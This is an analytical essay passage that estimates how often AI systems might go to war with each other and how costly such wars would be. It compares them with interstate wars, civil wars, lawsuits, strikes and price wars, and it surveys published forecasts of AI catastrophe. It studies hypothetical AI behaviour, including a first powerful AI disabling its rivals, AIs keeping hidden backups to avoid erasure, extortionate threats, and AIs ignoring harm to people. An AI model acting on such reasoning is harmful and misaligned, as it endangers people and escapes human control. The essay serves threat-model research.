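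Past wars give little guidance on how many disputes AI systems would have, because that depends on how many systems have goals and resources of their own, and there may be only one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the first powerful AI would permanently disable its rivals. In the simplest version, it succeeds if its attack is ready before a rival that starts later can prepare a defence. Suppose a defence takes 3 days to prepare. If an attack takes 6 days and the rival starts 60 days late, the attack is ready before the rival starts. If an attack takes 30 days and the rival starts 15 days late, the rival's defence is ready on day 18 and both survive.

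Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate at least a 92% chance that a single AI is left under one set of inputs, which they chose to illustrate the method, not as a forecast. If those inputs are roughly right, there might be one decisive attack and no later wars between AI systems. A yearly rate of war based on states that mostly survived their wars would then be of little use.

The share of value that a war destroys is also hard to estimate from history. The main datasets count battle deaths, and converting deaths into a share of everything people value requires a separate judgement. A war between AI systems might destroy mostly computers, or it might kill most people.

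The damage a war would do also affects the chance of war, because a more destructive war gives both sides more reason to avoid it. In Fey's model, where one side makes a single offer to an opponent of unknown strength, the risk of war is 80% if fighting would waste 20% of the prize and 60% if it would waste 40%. The expected loss therefore rises from 16% of the prize to 24%. Multiplying the original 80% risk by the new 40% loss would give 32%, a third too high. An estimate that combines the frequency of past wars with the power of future weapons can overstate the expected loss for the same reason.

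### Fewer wars, similar losses

Even a large fall in the number of wars may only slightly reduce the total loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 wars.

| | Number of wars | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wars | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Long wars | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| All wars | 100 | 5.9 on average | 590 |

Preventing all the short wars would cut the number of wars by 90% but their total cost by only 15%. Preventing two of the long wars would reduce the total cost by more, even though the number of wars would barely change.

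Battle deaths in real wars are spread even more unevenly. In Weisiger's data, wars of less than a year made up 72% of interstate wars but caused 5% of battle deaths.

Better information may mainly prevent short wars. Weisiger argues that heavy fighting soon corrects mistaken optimism, while fear of a rival's growing power can prolong a war for years. If he is right, AI systems that forecast well but couldn't make binding promises would fight much less often, but their total losses might not fall much.

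Fearon and Jin's model is more encouraging, because if hidden strength can prolong a war for years, AI systems that could prove their strength might prevent some of the long wars too. Nobody knows how many long wars each explanation accounts for. Nobody can tell at the outset which wars will be long, either, so a measure that prevented half of all wars regardless of their cause would halve the expected losses.

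### The average depends on the worst wars

The average loss is hard to estimate even for wars between people, because one very large war can raise it so much. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and about 16.6 million for the Second World War. That war alone adds about 175,000 deaths to the average across all 95 wars, or 22 times the median.

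The largest war so far may not be the largest possible. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. When a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, the average death toll of recorded wars is usually too low, because the record is unlikely to include the rarest and worst ones. Because a war can't kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb built an upper limit into their calculation, without which the data appear consistent with an infinite average. They found that the true average is at least 1.5 times the recorded one. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a figure of three times or more.

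Both figures depend on how quickly frequency falls with size for wars larger than any on record, which nobody can observe. If it falls faster than it does among recorded wars, the true average loss could be lower. But the calculation shows that two or even twenty centuries of data can leave that average uncertain by a large factor.

Losses from conflict between AI systems may not have the same upper limit as losses from past wars. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers groups that commit to creating things others regard as bad unless those others hand over resources. If such groups carried out their threats, the future could be "worse than nothing". The loss would then exceed 100% of the value at stake, which can't happen in a war that only destroys things.

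### How AI systems differ from states

States usually survive defeat. Only 28 of the 103 wars Weisiger studied ended in conquest. A victorious AI might erase its opponent, and a side that expects to be erased has little reason to surrender, so wars would tend to be more destructive. The effect on how often wars start is less clear. Fear of erasure should make an AI more willing to accept a poor deal, but it also makes any deal that weakens the AI more dangerous, since a stronger rival could erase it later.

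Copying makes war more likely, because an AI with hidden backups has less to lose by fighting and would accept fewer deals. If each side would normally lose 10 in a war over a prize worth 100, and backups cut one side's loss to 2, the bargaining range narrows from 20 to 12. Merging, which states can seldom do, would make war less likely, because two AI systems that built a joint successor would no longer be rivals.

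States also face each other repeatedly. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured the time between one conflict and the next in the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014. The intervals followed a power law, meaning that many were short and a few were very long. Under this pattern, a new conflict becomes less likely the longer a pair has been at peace. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* reports that for large conflicts worldwide, the length of the peace so far doesn't affect the wait for the next conflict. The two findings are compatible because a world war can begin between states that haven't fought each other for decades.

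Two new AI systems would have no long history of peace with each other. If one could disable the other in a single strike, it wouldn't have to fear retaliation, so an attack would be more likely. On the other hand, states sometimes fight to impress future opponents, and an AI with only one rival wouldn't have that motive.

There could be far more AI systems than the roughly 200 states that exist today, and more independent systems would probably mean more disputes. But the number of wars can't sensibly be forecast by applying the historical rate of one war a year for every 10,000 pairs of states. Ten thousand systems would form about 50 million pairs, which at that rate would fight 5,000 wars a year. Most of those pairs would have nothing to quarrel over, and copies with the same goal might act as one party.

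A state's population suffers in a war, and a government that ignores this may lose power. An AI that acted for itself would bear its own losses. That would make war less likely by removing one of Blattman's causes of war, leaders who fight while other people bear the losses. But such an AI might ignore the harm to people, as some leaders have ignored the harm to their own citizens.

Suppose a war between two AI systems would cause losses of 5 to each system and 60 to people. Settling would avoid all 70, but systems that counted only their own losses would see a benefit of 10, so they would be more likely to fight than systems that counted everyone's. An estimate based on the AI systems' own losses would also leave out six-sevenths of the damage. Clifton similarly distinguishes conflict that is harmful by the AI systems' standards from conflict that is harmful by ours.

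For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein qualify their view that people would probably be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. Some of the systems might side with people, but humanity could also become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between them. Peace between AI systems could also harm people. In the late nineteenth century, European powers divided up most of Africa with little fighting among themselves, and Africans suffered enormously.

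The remaining difference is speed. Most interstate wars last for months, which gives governments time to learn from the fighting. If AI systems could do most of their damage in minutes, they might discover which was stronger only after destroying what they were fighting over, so even a short war could cause heavy losses. But if the fighting came in many small steps, AI systems could analyse each result quickly and stop sooner than governments do. Speed therefore raises the estimated loss for conflicts that begin with one massive strike and lowers it for gradual ones.

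Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that greater intelligence and speed would change conflict as much as people expect, because opponents in war quickly learn to avoid being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even a perfect player can't gain an advantage over someone who chooses at random. This is a reason to keep estimates of AI conflict closer to the record of human wars. But the argument applies mainly to outguessing an opponent, and an AI could also gain an advantage by designing better weapons or copying itself.

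### Lawsuits, strikes, price wars and civil wars

Wars between states are only one possible reference class. Other conflicts resemble a clash between AI systems in different ways.

| Reference class | Main resemblance | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | No authority enforces promises | War is rare, but a few wars cause most of the losses |
| Civil wars | The sides share territory, and peace may require one of them to disarm | Conflicts can last for many years |
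| Lawsuits | The sides can make binding agreements and must disclose evidence | Very few disputes reach a full contest |
| Strikes | One side knows more about what it can afford | Fights are limited and usually end in a deal |
| Price wars | Rivals can't always tell who is keeping an agreement | Fights can start by mistake and recur |

Lawsuits give the most optimistic estimate. In American federal courts, only about one civil case in a hundred goes to trial, but judges dismiss or decide many of the others, so fewer end in a deal than that figure suggests. Unlike states, litigants also have a court that can enforce a settlement and order both sides to hand over evidence. Lawsuits are therefore a reasonable comparison only for AI systems that have solved the problems of disclosure and commitment.

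During a strike, workers lose wages and the company loses output. The strike can also reveal how much the company can afford to pay, as fighting can reveal military strength. But the two sides usually need each other afterwards, so neither wants to destroy the other. AI systems that depended on each other's work might limit their conflicts in the same way, though systems that could easily replace each other would have less reason to.

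Price wars show how an agreement can break down even if nobody cheats. Suppose two companies have an understanding to keep prices high, and one of them loses sales. Its rival may be offering secret discounts, or demand may have fallen. If the company responds by cutting prices, it can start a price war by mistake. AI systems that monitored a treaty with unreliable sensors would face the same problem. One difference is that a price war often benefits bystanders, because customers pay less.

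Civil wars give the most pessimistic estimate of how long a conflict might last. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, the longest civil war has lasted at least 63 years, compared with 11 for the longest interstate war. The median civil war since 1945 caused only 684 battle deaths, far below the interstate median of 7,900, partly because the interstate list excludes wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. But civil wars can be far deadlier than the median, as in China, where more than a million people died in battle from 1946 onwards.

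AI systems that ran on the same networks, often in the same countries, might resemble a government and rebels more than two states separated by a border. The resemblance would be strongest if peace required one side to give up its weapons or accept an off-switch, because that side would then have to trust the other completely. In that case, the conflict would probably last longer than a typical war between states.

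Estimates can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several classes to produce starting estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. These estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are interpreted and combined. Comparing AI to the arrival of a much more intelligent species gives an average of 6.7%, while comparing it to known extinction threats such as asteroids and bioweapons gives about 0.005%. Using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest values, reduces the figure for intelligent species to 0.5%.

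Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can answer with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate relies on. Here, someone who expects AI systems to settle as often as litigants do has to explain what would replace the court, while someone who expects them to fight like rebels and governments has to explain why they couldn't verify each other's promises.

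### Are there any published probabilities?

Researchers don't seem to have published a probability of war between AI systems. The AI estimates in Aird's database cover harm from AI in general or from systems whose goals conflict with ours. James Fodor's estimate of 0.05% for existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century excludes competition between powerful AI systems. Barnett's 5% is for misaligned AI causing human extinction, whether or not AI systems fight one another.

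*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that AI had contributed to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. One of the five named scenarios was a war between people that developments in AI had made worse. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. These estimates are conditional on a catastrophe having occurred, so they don't give the chance that such a war will happen. They also don't cover a war that AI systems start and fight themselves.

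Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* had a median forecast of 10% from 36 forecasters. This is close to the historical rate of major war, since a risk of 2% a year comes to just under 10% over five years. The forecasters may have expected AGI to make little difference, or expected its dangers and benefits to cancel out. Some may have started from the historical rate and seen no strong reason to change it.

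The most recent related figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026. It asked experts for the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answer was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The report gives no separate figure for conflict between AI systems. But a war between them that killed that many people would presumably count as AI-related, so these estimates imply a probability of at most 10%, even with rapid progress. Conflicts that killed fewer people, or destroyed only machines, could be much more likely.

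The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They and the other forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. If clashes between AI systems cause some of these smaller disasters, researchers could start counting them and estimate their frequency from data instead of guessing. It would take much longer to learn how bad the worst clashes could be, because the first few dozen clashes would probably not include any of the worst.
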